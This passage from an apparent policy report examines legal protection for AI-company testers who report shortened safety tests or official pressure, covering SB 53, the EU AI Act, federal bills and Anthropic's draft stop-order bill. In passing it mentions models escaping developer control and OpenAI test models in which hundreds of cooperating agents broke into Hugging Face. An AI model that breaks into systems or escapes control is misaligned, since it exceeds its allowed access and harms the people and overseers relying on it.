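The draft would also override some state AI laws for three years. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. A federal whistleblower rule weaker than California's could therefore leave Californians with less protection. General employment laws such as New York's section 740 are less likely to be at risk, because the draft targets rules on how companies build AI models.

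Obernolte and Trahan have since split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, and it is unclear how much protection for staff survived the split. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting that bill to override only less strict state laws, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

### Protection in the European Union

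European law also ties protection to violations, but it defines them more broadly. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to anyone who reports a breach of the Act. This protection took effect on 2 August 2026.

The directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, volunteers, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation for the report. SB 53 has no similar protection, which LawAI thinks could discourage people from reporting in the San Francisco area, where couples often both work in AI.

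To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. She can report a breach that has happened or is very likely to happen, and it does not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule.

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods and to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. An engineer at the company's Paris office could argue that a one-week biological test was too superficial to count as a proper evaluation, even though the act doesn't prescribe three weeks. The directive would protect her if she had reasonable grounds to think so, even if regulators later disagreed.

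She could use her employer's internal channel or go straight to the authorities. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has also run an encrypted online tool for anonymous reports since November 2025. People who used it in its first eight months took a greater risk, because Article 87 did not yet apply.

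Unlike the American laws, the directive protects people who go public if they have reported to the authorities and the authorities have not taken appropriate action in time, if the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. This protection is close to the fourth request in the Right to Warn letter, although the directive still requires a suspected breach.

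Member states must provide remedies, including temporary court orders and full compensation, but the details depend on national law. Employees can't sign these rights away, even in an arbitration agreement. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

The engineer in San Francisco could send a report through the AI Office's tool, but an American court would be unlikely to apply the directive if her employer dismissed her.

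### The shortened test under each law

Each row of the table assumes that the engineer works where the law applies and that her employer is large enough to be covered.

| Law | Is her report protected? | What decides it | Where she can report | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law, before SB 53 | Probably not | No law required the longer test | Government agency, manager, or colleague who can fix the problem | Damages, court orders |
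| SB 53, breach of the company's framework | Yes, if the framework required the longer test | How the company worded it | Same as above | Damages, temporary court orders, legal fees |
| SB 53, danger without a breach | Uncertain | Whether she has reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic risk | State attorney general, federal authority, manager, or covered colleague who can act | Same as above |
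| New York's general law | Arguable | Whether an under-tested model is a "substantial and specific danger" | Supervisor or public body, normally after trying to tell the employer | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois' general law | Arguable | Much the same question as in New York | Government agency, supervisor or board member, among others | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages |
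| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only if the company is listed and may have misled investors | What it told them about testing | Federal agency, Congress or supervisor | Reinstatement, lost pay |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Arguable | Whether she reasonably believes the company failed to respond to a danger | Regulator, law enforcement, member of Congress, or manager | Reinstatement, double lost pay, damages |
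| Great American AI Act (draft) | Open | Whether Congress follows Grassley's bill or SB 53 | Inside the company or to government | Depends on the final text |
| EU directive and AI Act | Probably | Whether she has reasonable grounds to suspect inadequate evaluation | Internal channel, national authority or AI Office; the public in some cases | Full compensation, temporary court orders, under national law |

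She would be much safer if, during the first week, the model had correctly explained a hidden step in making a pathogen. She could then report that the company was preparing to release a model with a known danger, and most of the uncertain answers in the table would be in her favour.

Laws that base protection on danger give more protection to an engineer who has found a problem than to one whose manager stopped her from looking. A company that wants to avoid protected disclosures could therefore benefit from testing less. Legislators could fix this by also protecting staff who report that a company skipped or shortened a planned safety test, whatever the test might have found.

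### The case against broader protection

Employers can fairly complain that a "substantial and specific danger" is hard to identify in advance. Engineers often argue about how long tests should run, and if every such argument might be a protected disclosure, managers would have to consult a lawyer before giving a critical performance review to anyone who took part. SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties is crude, but it at least makes clear that the law is about disasters.

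Supporters reply that the phrase has applied to federal agencies for decades. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told the Washington Post that a shortage of officers was making parks and a busy highway less safe. The government dismissed her. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the law protected some of what she had said about the highway, and she later got her job back.

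Judges in Chambers's case considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. This standard answers part of the complaint, because vague worries and remote possibilities don't qualify. It could also be hard for the engineer to meet. Chambers could point to traffic accidents, while the engineer would have to argue that the model might have a dangerous skill, that a longer test would have found it, and that someone would use it to cause harm. A judge could find this too speculative, even though the possible harm was far worse.

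Another complaint is that Grassley's bill covers too many employers. It applies to any business that pays people for work, and its definition of AI includes machine learning in general, though it excludes common products such as word processors. A small firm that uses AI to sort job applications could face a claim for double back pay. This is a good reason to add a size threshold, as California did, but it doesn't justify California's decision to protect only certain staff at the largest developers.

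The argument for that second limit is that specialists make better-informed reports, which LawAI accepts as an advantage of SB 53. But many useful reports need no expertise. An assistant who reads an email ordering a shorter biological test can report the order without knowing any biology, and the attorney general can ask the biologists whether the change matters.

Broader protection could also lead employees who expect to be dismissed for poor work to report a danger first, hoping to make their employer afraid to dismiss them. The reasonable-belief requirement deters some of these reports, and the employer can still win by proving that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But it would have to pay lawyers to prove this, so some companies would keep or pay off employees they had good reason to dismiss.

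Grassley's bill could also put secrets at risk, because it would let staff take details of a biological test to any of more than 500 members of Congress, whose offices vary in how well they can protect such material. California exempts such reports from its public records law and tells its attorney general to consider security and trade secrets before passing them on. Congress could add similar precautions to the federal bill without protecting fewer people.

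## Should the law forbid the pressure itself, and who hears a complaint about the government?

A whistleblower law may help a tester whose company fires her for reporting that her manager threatened her over a test result. But if she gives in and changes the result without reporting the threat, a law against retaliation doesn't apply, because no one has retaliated against her.

Most American legislation for AI staff takes this approach. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, for example, would require companies to "refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers", as DLA Piper puts it. These laws also tend to send reports to the government, which is a problem if the threat came from a government official.

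Aviation and trucking have rules against the pressure itself.

### Aircraft certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft. The company pays them, but they act for the regulator when they decide whether an aircraft meets the safety rules. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress wanted to know how free these employees were to say no.

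Boeing surveyed its certifiers in 2016, while it was certifying the MAX. According to the House transportation committee, 39% of those who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey suggests that many certifiers would have hesitated to complain, though it doesn't show that pressure caused the crashes.

In December 2020, Congress passed a certification law that makes it illegal for a supervisor at a maker of large aircraft to interfere with a certifier's work (U.S. Code, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*). Interference is illegal even if the certifier suffers no retaliation, and the certifier must promptly report it.

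The U.S. Code defines interference as either "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the certifier improperly, or giving certifiers other duties that conflict with their work for the regulator.

The FAA can fine a supervisor for each violation, but the basic maximum for an individual is only $1,100, before adjustment for inflation. No supervisor is publicly known to have paid such a fine. The agency has pursued Boeing itself, as it did before the new law. In September 2025 it proposed $3.1 million in fines for a range of alleged safety violations. One allegation was that a Boeing employee had pressed a certifier to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule, even though the certifier believed the plane did not meet the standards.

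The law did not end the pressure. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit in ways that reduced interference, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through decisions on pay and whom to furlough first.

### Truck drivers

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates trucks and buses. Its 2015 rule, *Prohibiting Coercion of Commercial Motor Vehicle Drivers*, protects drivers from threats by their employer and by the businesses that send, receive or arrange the freight. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Coercion prohibited* bars all of them from coercing a driver into breaking safety rules such as the limits on driving time.

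Suppose a warehouse threatens to stop giving a driver business unless he delivers a load tonight. He replies that he has already driven for 11 hours, the usual daily maximum. If the warehouse then repeats the threat, it has broken the rule. It doesn't matter whether he gives in or whether the warehouse carries out the threat, according to the official guidance reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Coercion prohibited*.

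The driver has 90 days to complain to the FMCSA. While the rule was being drafted, the U.S. Department of Transportation acknowledged that drivers would "bear a substantial burden of proof" and would have to identify themselves.

There is little public information on enforcement. An unofficial database, TruckCodex's *390.6-COERCION*, lists 115 citations from roadside inspections, a small number for an industry with millions of drivers. That could mean the rule deters threats or that few drivers report them. Roadside inspections are also a poor way to find threats made over the phone.

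### What AI testers could borrow

AI testers work under much less definite rules than aircraft certifiers or truck drivers. An aircraft certifier acts for the FAA, while an AI tester's duties usually come from her employer. A truck driver must obey a limit measured in hours, but the law sets no minimum length for a biological test.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. Legislators could build on it with a new law that forbids anyone to threaten a tester into changing a result, or into skipping or shortening a test that the framework requires.

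The trucking rule requires the driver to object first, and that requirement would work well here. A tester could write to her manager that a one-week test would breach the framework. He could then explain why she was wrong or take the question to the executives, but he could not threaten her. Managers could still set deadlines and argue about them, which addresses the worry that a ban on pressure would outlaw ordinary management. Such a rule would do little for a tester whose employer had promised only "appropriate" testing.

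The aviation rule on conflicting duties may be even more useful, because nobody has to prove a threat. A similar rule could bar a company from making one person responsible for both a safety test and an on-time launch. Legislators could extend it to bonuses, so that testers don't lose money by finding a problem.

Legislators could also cover outsiders, as the trucking rule does. An investor or major customer can threaten to withdraw its money unless a company releases a model, and a rule that covered only supervisors would not apply to that threat.

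The complaint process would be harder to copy, because so few people run each test that even an anonymous complaint may expose the tester. An inspector who regularly questioned all the testers would be more likely to hear about a threat without revealing who mentioned it.

Neither industry's rule was designed for threats from government officials. Some of those threats already violate the First Amendment, but only if the official is trying to punish or suppress speech. An official who threatens a company to get a model released sooner may not be trying to do either.

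### Complaining about an official

Suppose a Pentagon official tells an AI developer's executives that the company will lose its contract unless it drops a finding that its model is too unreliable for a military task. The executives order a tester to rewrite her report. She could complain about the official to Congress, an inspector general, a court or the press.

A member of Congress can question officials in public, and a committee can subpoena their emails. The majority party usually controls subpoenas, so a complaint about the administration should get a more serious hearing from January, when Democrats take over both chambers. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help Congress respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. The caucus cannot issue subpoenas, but its members could pass a complaint to a committee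 that can.

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal agencies who can demand documents from the agency and have staff to investigate without waiting for a hearing. But the president can remove them, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but did not reinstate them. An employee might reasonably wonder how hard their successors will pursue an investigation that could embarrass the White House.

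A court can stop an unlawful order, but the company usually has to bring the case. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's penalties. But when the government restricted Fable 5, the company negotiated instead, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Negotiating may have been the quickest way to restore the model, but it meant no judge examined how officials had behaved.

An employee would struggle to bring the case herself. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit by people who said federal officials had pushed social media companies to remove their posts. The companies had their own reasons for moderating content, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the government was likely to cause them future harm. A tester would face a similar problem if her executives claimed they had rewritten the report on their own judgement. The court also ruled in *Egbert v.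 Boule* (2022) that people can't claim damages from individual federal officers for First Amendment retaliation.

Journalists can publish quickly, as they did with the anonymous accounts of the calls before the Fable 5 order. But readers can't easily check such accounts, and American whistleblower laws rarely protect people at private companies who go to the press first.

### When the employer is a federal contractor

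Two federal laws protect the tester in this example better than the AI laws do, because her employer has a government contract. They are 41 U.S.C. 4712, which covers contractors' staff in general, and 10 U.S.C. 4701, which covers staff of Pentagon and NASA contractors.

Both laws protect people who report evidence of an "abuse of authority" over a federal contract, which means an arbitrary use of power that conflicts with the agency's mission or with the successful performance of the contract. Making a contractor hide that a model is unreliable could well qualify. The laws also protect reports of gross waste, violations of law related to the contract, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

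She only needs to reasonably believe that her information is evidence of one of these things. She can take it to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (which audits federal spending for Congress), law enforcement, a court, the agency staff who oversee the contract, or someone at her company who investigates misconduct. This protection doesn't cover taking it to a journalist.

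If her employer punishes her, she has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency, in this example the defence secretary, whose own official made the threat, then decides whether to order the company to reinstate or compensate her. If he refuses, or if nobody has decided within 210 days of her complaint, she can take the company to federal court and ask for a jury, though an investigation that overruns can delay this. She need only show that her report contributed to her punishment, as under SB 53, and no arbitration agreement can take these rights away.

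The laws also cover cases where an official asks the company to fire her. The company is still liable unless the official had the authority to give such an order and left it no choice. But both laws punish only the employer, so she could win her job back while the official who made the threat might face no consequences.

They are much less useful if the pressure has nothing to do with a contract. The June order against Fable 5 was an export control, so an employee who thought it abusive would have had trouble connecting it to a contract. If her complaint was that officials had withdrawn a safe model, she would probably not be reporting a danger to the public either. An employee under pressure to release a dangerous model early would have a much stronger case.

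### Classified information

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use AI models for secret work, so evidence of improper pressure may be classified. The contractor laws give nobody a new right to disclose classified information. The tester could report such evidence only through an approved route to someone with the necessary clearance, and she could be prosecuted for giving it to a journalist.

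Both laws also exclude contractors' staff who report on the activities of an intelligence agency or who learned of a problem while working for one. If the tester discovered the pressure while adapting a model for the National Security Agency, she would have to rely on a different law, 50 U.S.C. 3234. It protects intelligence contractors' staff who report to certain officials, inspectors general and congressional committees. But the president enforces it, so it is poor protection if the pressure came from the White House.

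Officials can also keep their reasons private without classifying them. When Just Security examined the Fable 5 order, the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. An employee who heard only that "the government has concerns" would struggle to judge whether anyone had abused their authority.

### Anthropic's draft stop order

A stop order would give officials a formal way to halt a dangerous model, so they would have less reason to threaten the company in private. Anthropic drafted one version in a bill that it sent to members of Congress. Politico published the bill on 16 October 2026, and Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own.

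Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, and that Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and opposes the draft, says the Commerce Secretary would have to approve each case personally.

To get an order, the department would have to show four things:

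1. The model poses an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
2. The risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.
3. There is a specific explanation of how and when the harm could happen.
4. Nothing less restrictive would prevent it.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. An order would expire after 45 days, and the department would have to prove its case again to renew it.

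The draft also covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi calls this coverage a big improvement despite wanting Anthropic to abandon its approach.

Outside evaluators would look for dangerous models and have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that developers would pay the evaluators, but the payment would not depend on their findings. The evaluators would have to register with the department but would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the "least bothersome" audits, which would leave the government with less evidence.

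### Is the bar too high?

Critics' main complaint is that a dangerous model would rarely meet these conditions in time. Suppose a tester finds that a model can explain a hidden step in making a pathogen. The department could show that the model might help someone kill thousands of people, but it would struggle to show when, because nobody can know when a murderer will first ask about that step. Wiblin isn't even sure that a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would count as imminent under the draft.

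The conditions also depend on good testing. If the company had cut the biological test to a week and missed the hidden step, the department might never have learned enough to go to court. Anthropic's draft would require developers to test for serious risks and protect whistleblowers, but those protections don't help if testers don't have enough time to find a danger.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects to how the judge would weigh the case. The draft requires the court to consider the harm that stopping a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm that leaving it running could do. A sensible judge would consider that anyway, since the department has to prove a catastrophic risk, but Congress could easily add it to the text.

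He also objects to how the draft treats the states, in comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Another clause appears to stop states from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk, even through their courts. Wiblin points out that a drafting error leaves this clause without effect, but its purpose seems clear. Eight states are already trying to use this power by suing OpenAI and asking for a ban on further tests of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards.

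In June, Anthropic argued that Congress should override state laws only if it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal* (2026). Critics thought the October draft fell well short of that. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the company would revise the draft. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the new version would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model, but he did not say that states could order a shutdown themselves.

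### The case for strict review

Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but he agreed that the bar for using it "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

Anthropic has an obvious interest in making itself hard to stop, but an administration also recently punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. Bullock thinks the draft is too weak, but accepts that people who take safety seriously might want to limit the shutdown power if they don't trust the president to use it responsibly. Wiblin also accepts this concern, but would address it by leaving more power with the states.

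Strict review could have prevented the Fable 5 order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* argues that companies now know the government can suspend their products with little warning, under unpublished criteria. On the public evidence, the Commerce Department would have lost under Anthropic's test, because nobody has shown an imminent risk of 50 deaths. If the National Security Agency had stronger evidence, a judge could have examined it in secret.

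The Pentagon case helps explain why Anthropic wants judges to decide without deferring to officials. If a judge asked only whether a stop order was reasonable, as the D.C. Circuit did with the supply-chain designation, officials could stop a model on evidence the judge found unpersuasive.

The case for strict review is much stronger for a long shutdown than for a short one. If a judge wrongly stops a model for a few days, the developer loses revenue and its customers lose a useful tool, but if she wrongly leaves it running, someone may use it to release a pathogen. A law could let her grant a brief order on limited evidence and then require the government to meet a much higher standard to extend it.

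American workplace safety law, which Cimino cited as a comparison, already works roughly this way. When a workplace presents an imminent danger, the Labor Department can ask a judge for an emergency order without first notifying the employer. That order can last at most five days. An official could still abuse such an order just before a launch, but would first have to persuade a judge.

The draft lets one cabinet member decide whether to bring a case, and that official might ignore a danger because the company is a political ally. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same federal court. This would reduce that risk, and the judge would still protect against a hostile official.

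### Rival bills in Congress

The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with four other members from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models and write detailed safety rules. Bullock considers its emergency shutdown power much stronger than the one in Anthropic's draft. Trahan's planned rewrite would spare stricter state laws and add audits for companies that use AI to build better AI with little human involvement.

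A group of senators has discussed letting the government block a release and the company challenge the decision in court afterwards, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available while the judge decides, so the public would bear the risk of any delay. Under the senators' proposal, the model could stay blocked during the case, and the company would bear the cost.

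Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, have been preparing a bill on catastrophic AI risks. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. But Congress left for its election break without acting on the Senate's blocking proposal, and Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not take up AI before the election.

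The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let officials order a company to shut down a model that endangered lives or the economy. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the bill as requiring companies to build in a switch that a person can use. Anthropic opposes mandatory switches for entire models. It told California's governor in October that disabling a single AI agent or cutting off one customer would work better. That may be true when one customer is misusing a model, but these narrower measures would be less reassuring if hundreds of agents were cooperating, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

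Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would rely more on checks before release. Their bill would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems and bar companies from deploying one without taking part in the programme. Government testers could then find dangers that a company's own staff had missed or had no time to look for, but the testers might also need protection from officials who wanted the model released.

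### Would a stop order end the private threats?

Cimino said that Anthropic's stop order would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. Officials who expected to lose in court could therefore still restrict a model as they restricted Fable 5, or call the chief executive and threaten to do so. A very strict test might make these options more tempting.

Congress could deal with this by also forbidding officials to use a contract, licence or export control as a threat to influence a release decision. Officials could still warn and persuade. For example, an official could tell a company that a foreign group was planning an attack and ask it to delay the release by a week, but could not threaten to take away its Pentagon contract if it refused.

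Such a ban would be hard to enforce if officials made their requests only by phone. Congress could require any official who asks a company to release, delay or withdraw a model to record the request and the reasons within a day, and to send a copy to an inspector general and a congressional committee. Both could keep classified details secret. A tester ordered to rewrite her report could then ask them to check whether an official had contacted the company that week, without having to prove what was said on a call she wasn't on.

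## Do reporting channels and rewards bring out the warnings that matter?

A record of officials' calls helps a tester only if she decides to complain. Companies and governments try to encourage such complaints with hotlines, legal protection and, in some industries, a share of the fine. Studies from other fields suggest that rewards increase reporting and fear of retaliation discourages it. But very little of this research comes from AI companies, and much of it concerns fraud, where someone has broken a law and a regulator can collect a large penalty.

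### What AI staff say about their channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One person expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took the whistleblowing training.

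AIWI's interviews show that some insiders distrusted the channels, but not how many, because AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or what percentage gave each answer. It also campaigns for better channels, and people who distrust their employer are probably more willing to talk to such a group. *Call on AI Companies*, which draws on the same research, adds that at least one company's system had made an "okay" impression. The interviews took place before SB 53 required large developers to run anonymous channels, so insiders who distrusted the channels then may no longer do so.

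AIWI and Coventry University are running a more careful survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns staff have, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they could use. Respondents don't have to name their employer. To keep out impostors, the survey includes trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer. AIWI has promised a report but was still inviting staff to take part in June 2026. It says it will not compare companies, so the results may not show which company's channel works best.

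Research of this kind can itself meet resistance. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

Two other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond the largest developers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which workers kept quiet about safety because they feared for their reputations. *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (University of Manchester) says workplace culture stops engineers from acting on what they know, a claim the researchers plan to test with a larger survey.

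Workers in general are also reluctant to report misconduct. Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) describes a poll of more than 1,000 Americans, in which a third said fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting it and more than 40% had not heard of government whistleblower programmes. The results suggest that AI staff may not be unusually timid, though the law firm that commissioned the poll represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in the subject.

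AI staff share their worries with one another. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a colleague wrote in a group chat that he had only said "what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Another wrote that he "took the group chat public". A board that judged staff mood by the number of hotline reports could easily miss these worries.

Some people also keep quiet because they aren't sure they are right. AIWI's founders talked to more than 50 people in the field over about a year, and *Launching Third Opinion* explains that staff often struggle to find out whether a worry is well founded. Few people understand the work, and confidentiality agreements make it risky to ask an outside expert. In 2024 the founders set up a service that sends suitable experts anonymous questions with company secrets removed. An engineer whose manager has shortened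 a biological test might use it to ask how long such tests normally take.

### Talking to outside reviewers

Staff may hold back from outside reviewers too. Homewood and colleagues expect some employees to fear retaliation or think that speaking up will change nothing, and others to worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Their disclosures could also be used against the company in court if they showed that managers knew about a danger and ignored it.

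A shared financial stake can discourage a whole team from reporting problems. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees acted dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward, and they note that a model launch or a rise in a company's value could have the same effect. Most people at a frontier developer own shares or hope to, so a tester who tells a reviewer about a skipped test may cost her friends money.

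This argument is plausible, but the evidence comes from audits and experiments elsewhere, and nobody has measured how frank AI staff are with reviewers. Tomek Korbak's efforts to get METR more access, before OpenAI dismissed him, show that some staff want outsiders to know more. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear explanation of what staff may share. Providing that explanation would cost a company almost nothing.

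### Thirty people who reported

The most detailed research aimed at AI policy looks at whistleblowers in other fields. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and news reports to collect 58 pieces of information.

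Many details were missing, so the figures are often ranges. For example, 17 of the 30 people definitely suffered retaliation and the evidence on three others was unclear, so the share who suffered it is between 57% and 67%.

| | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral reason for reporting | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Were held back by fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
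| Were held back by doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Told someone inside the organisation first | 50% |
| Ended by telling someone outside | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |

Money seems to have mattered less than conscience, but only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so these cases are weak evidence of what people would do if a reward were available. People also had mixed motives. An investigator who dismissed everyone with a grudge would have ignored at least a third of these cases, even though a grudge doesn't make a report false.

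Half of the group went to an outsider first, a larger share than in some other samples. According to AIWI, about three-quarters of the people who received rewards from the SEC, the markets regulator, in 2021 had first tried to fix the problem internally. In Transformer, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes that nearly all of them had tried an official channel before they called him. None of these samples includes people whose employer listened and solved the problem, because those people had no reason to go further.

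AIWI has also collected six cases of named whistleblowers from AI and technology companies. All six tried internal channels first, and in each case the company changed something. These cases may not be typical, because AIWI chose them after reviewing more than 70, and warnings that achieve nothing are less likely to become well known. The whistleblowers also didn't always benefit. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but he still has no job.

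AIWI lists another 16 cases in which insiders went to journalists anonymously, though that anonymity can be fragile. In one of these cases, OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories based on leaks with internal messages, emails and documents to work out which employees had access to the information.

### The people missing from the sample

Everyone in Beri and Baker's sample reported something, so the sample alone cannot show how people who report differ from people who don't.

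Suppose 1,000 people discover wrongdoing, and 900 of them find it morally troubling. If 27 of those 900 report it, and so do three of the other 100, both groups report at the same rate, 3%, so conscience makes no difference. But 90% of the whistleblowers are morally troubled, so a researcher who studied only those 30 people might conclude that conscience drives people to report.

The same problem affects the figures on fear, because interviews with people who spoke up can't show how many others stayed silent for fear of retaliation. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and looked for information on colleagues who had stayed quiet, but found too little to publish. They also admit that their lists favour famous cases. That probably explains why so few of their whistleblowers were anonymous, and it may exaggerate retaliation, since a dismissal is more newsworthy than a problem that was quietly corrected.

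Some of their findings match other research. A study of 26 people who exposed fraud at drug companies found that their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though all had brought lawsuits that could pay a reward. But this study also left out people who stayed silent.

The cases also unfolded more slowly than a release decision. In the typical case the wrongdoing lasted about three years, and at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering it. Someone who takes six months to report a long-running fraud can still help to stop it, but a tester who waits that long to report a skipped test will usually be far too late to affect the launch.

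Beri and Baker use their findings to recommend an AI whistleblower office that would pay rewards, take anonymous tips, prohibit retaliation and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. The findings don't show that such an office would work, because most people in the sample never had access to one. The advice service has the best support from AI staff, since it would address the uncertainty that AIWI's founders heard about.

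### Evidence from company records

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, avoided part of this problem by starting with frauds instead of whistleblowers. It examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to see who had exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17% of cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

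The researchers then compared healthcare with other industries. The False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the US government sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers, usually 15% to 30%. Healthcare companies get much of their income from the government, so their staff can often use this law. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. The researchers found no sign that the rewards had produced more frivolous lawsuits.

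This is some of the best evidence that rewards work, although healthcare may differ from other industries in other ways, such as how easily a clerk can spot a false bill. The sample also contains only frauds that someone eventually discovered. The evidence carries over to AI companies in one respect, because insiders there also see things that auditors and regulators miss. Unlike a false bill, though, a one-week biological test may break no clear rule and have no dollar value.

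In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records of nearly two million reports to internal hotlines at more than 1,000 listed American companies, all customers of the same hotline supplier. Companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

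It isn't clear that the reports caused the improvement. A company with decent managers might receive more reports because staff trust it, and face fewer lawsuits because it behaves better. Many hotline reports also concern everyday disputes between colleagues, not dangerous technology. Still, the study gives boards a good reason to worry about a hotline that receives no reports. If an AI company's safety staff made no reports all year, its directors should find out whether those staff knew the channel existed before treating the number as reassuring.

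### What people do when someone asks them to behave badly

In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange tested how well people predict their own courage. They told students in Amsterdam about a sensory deprivation experiment whose participants had supposedly panicked and hallucinated. A researcher then asked each student to write an enthusiastic message recruiting friends for a similar experiment, without mentioning the harm. He left the room for a few minutes, and forms on a table let students report the experiment to an ethics committee, anonymously if they wished.

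The researchers described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do.

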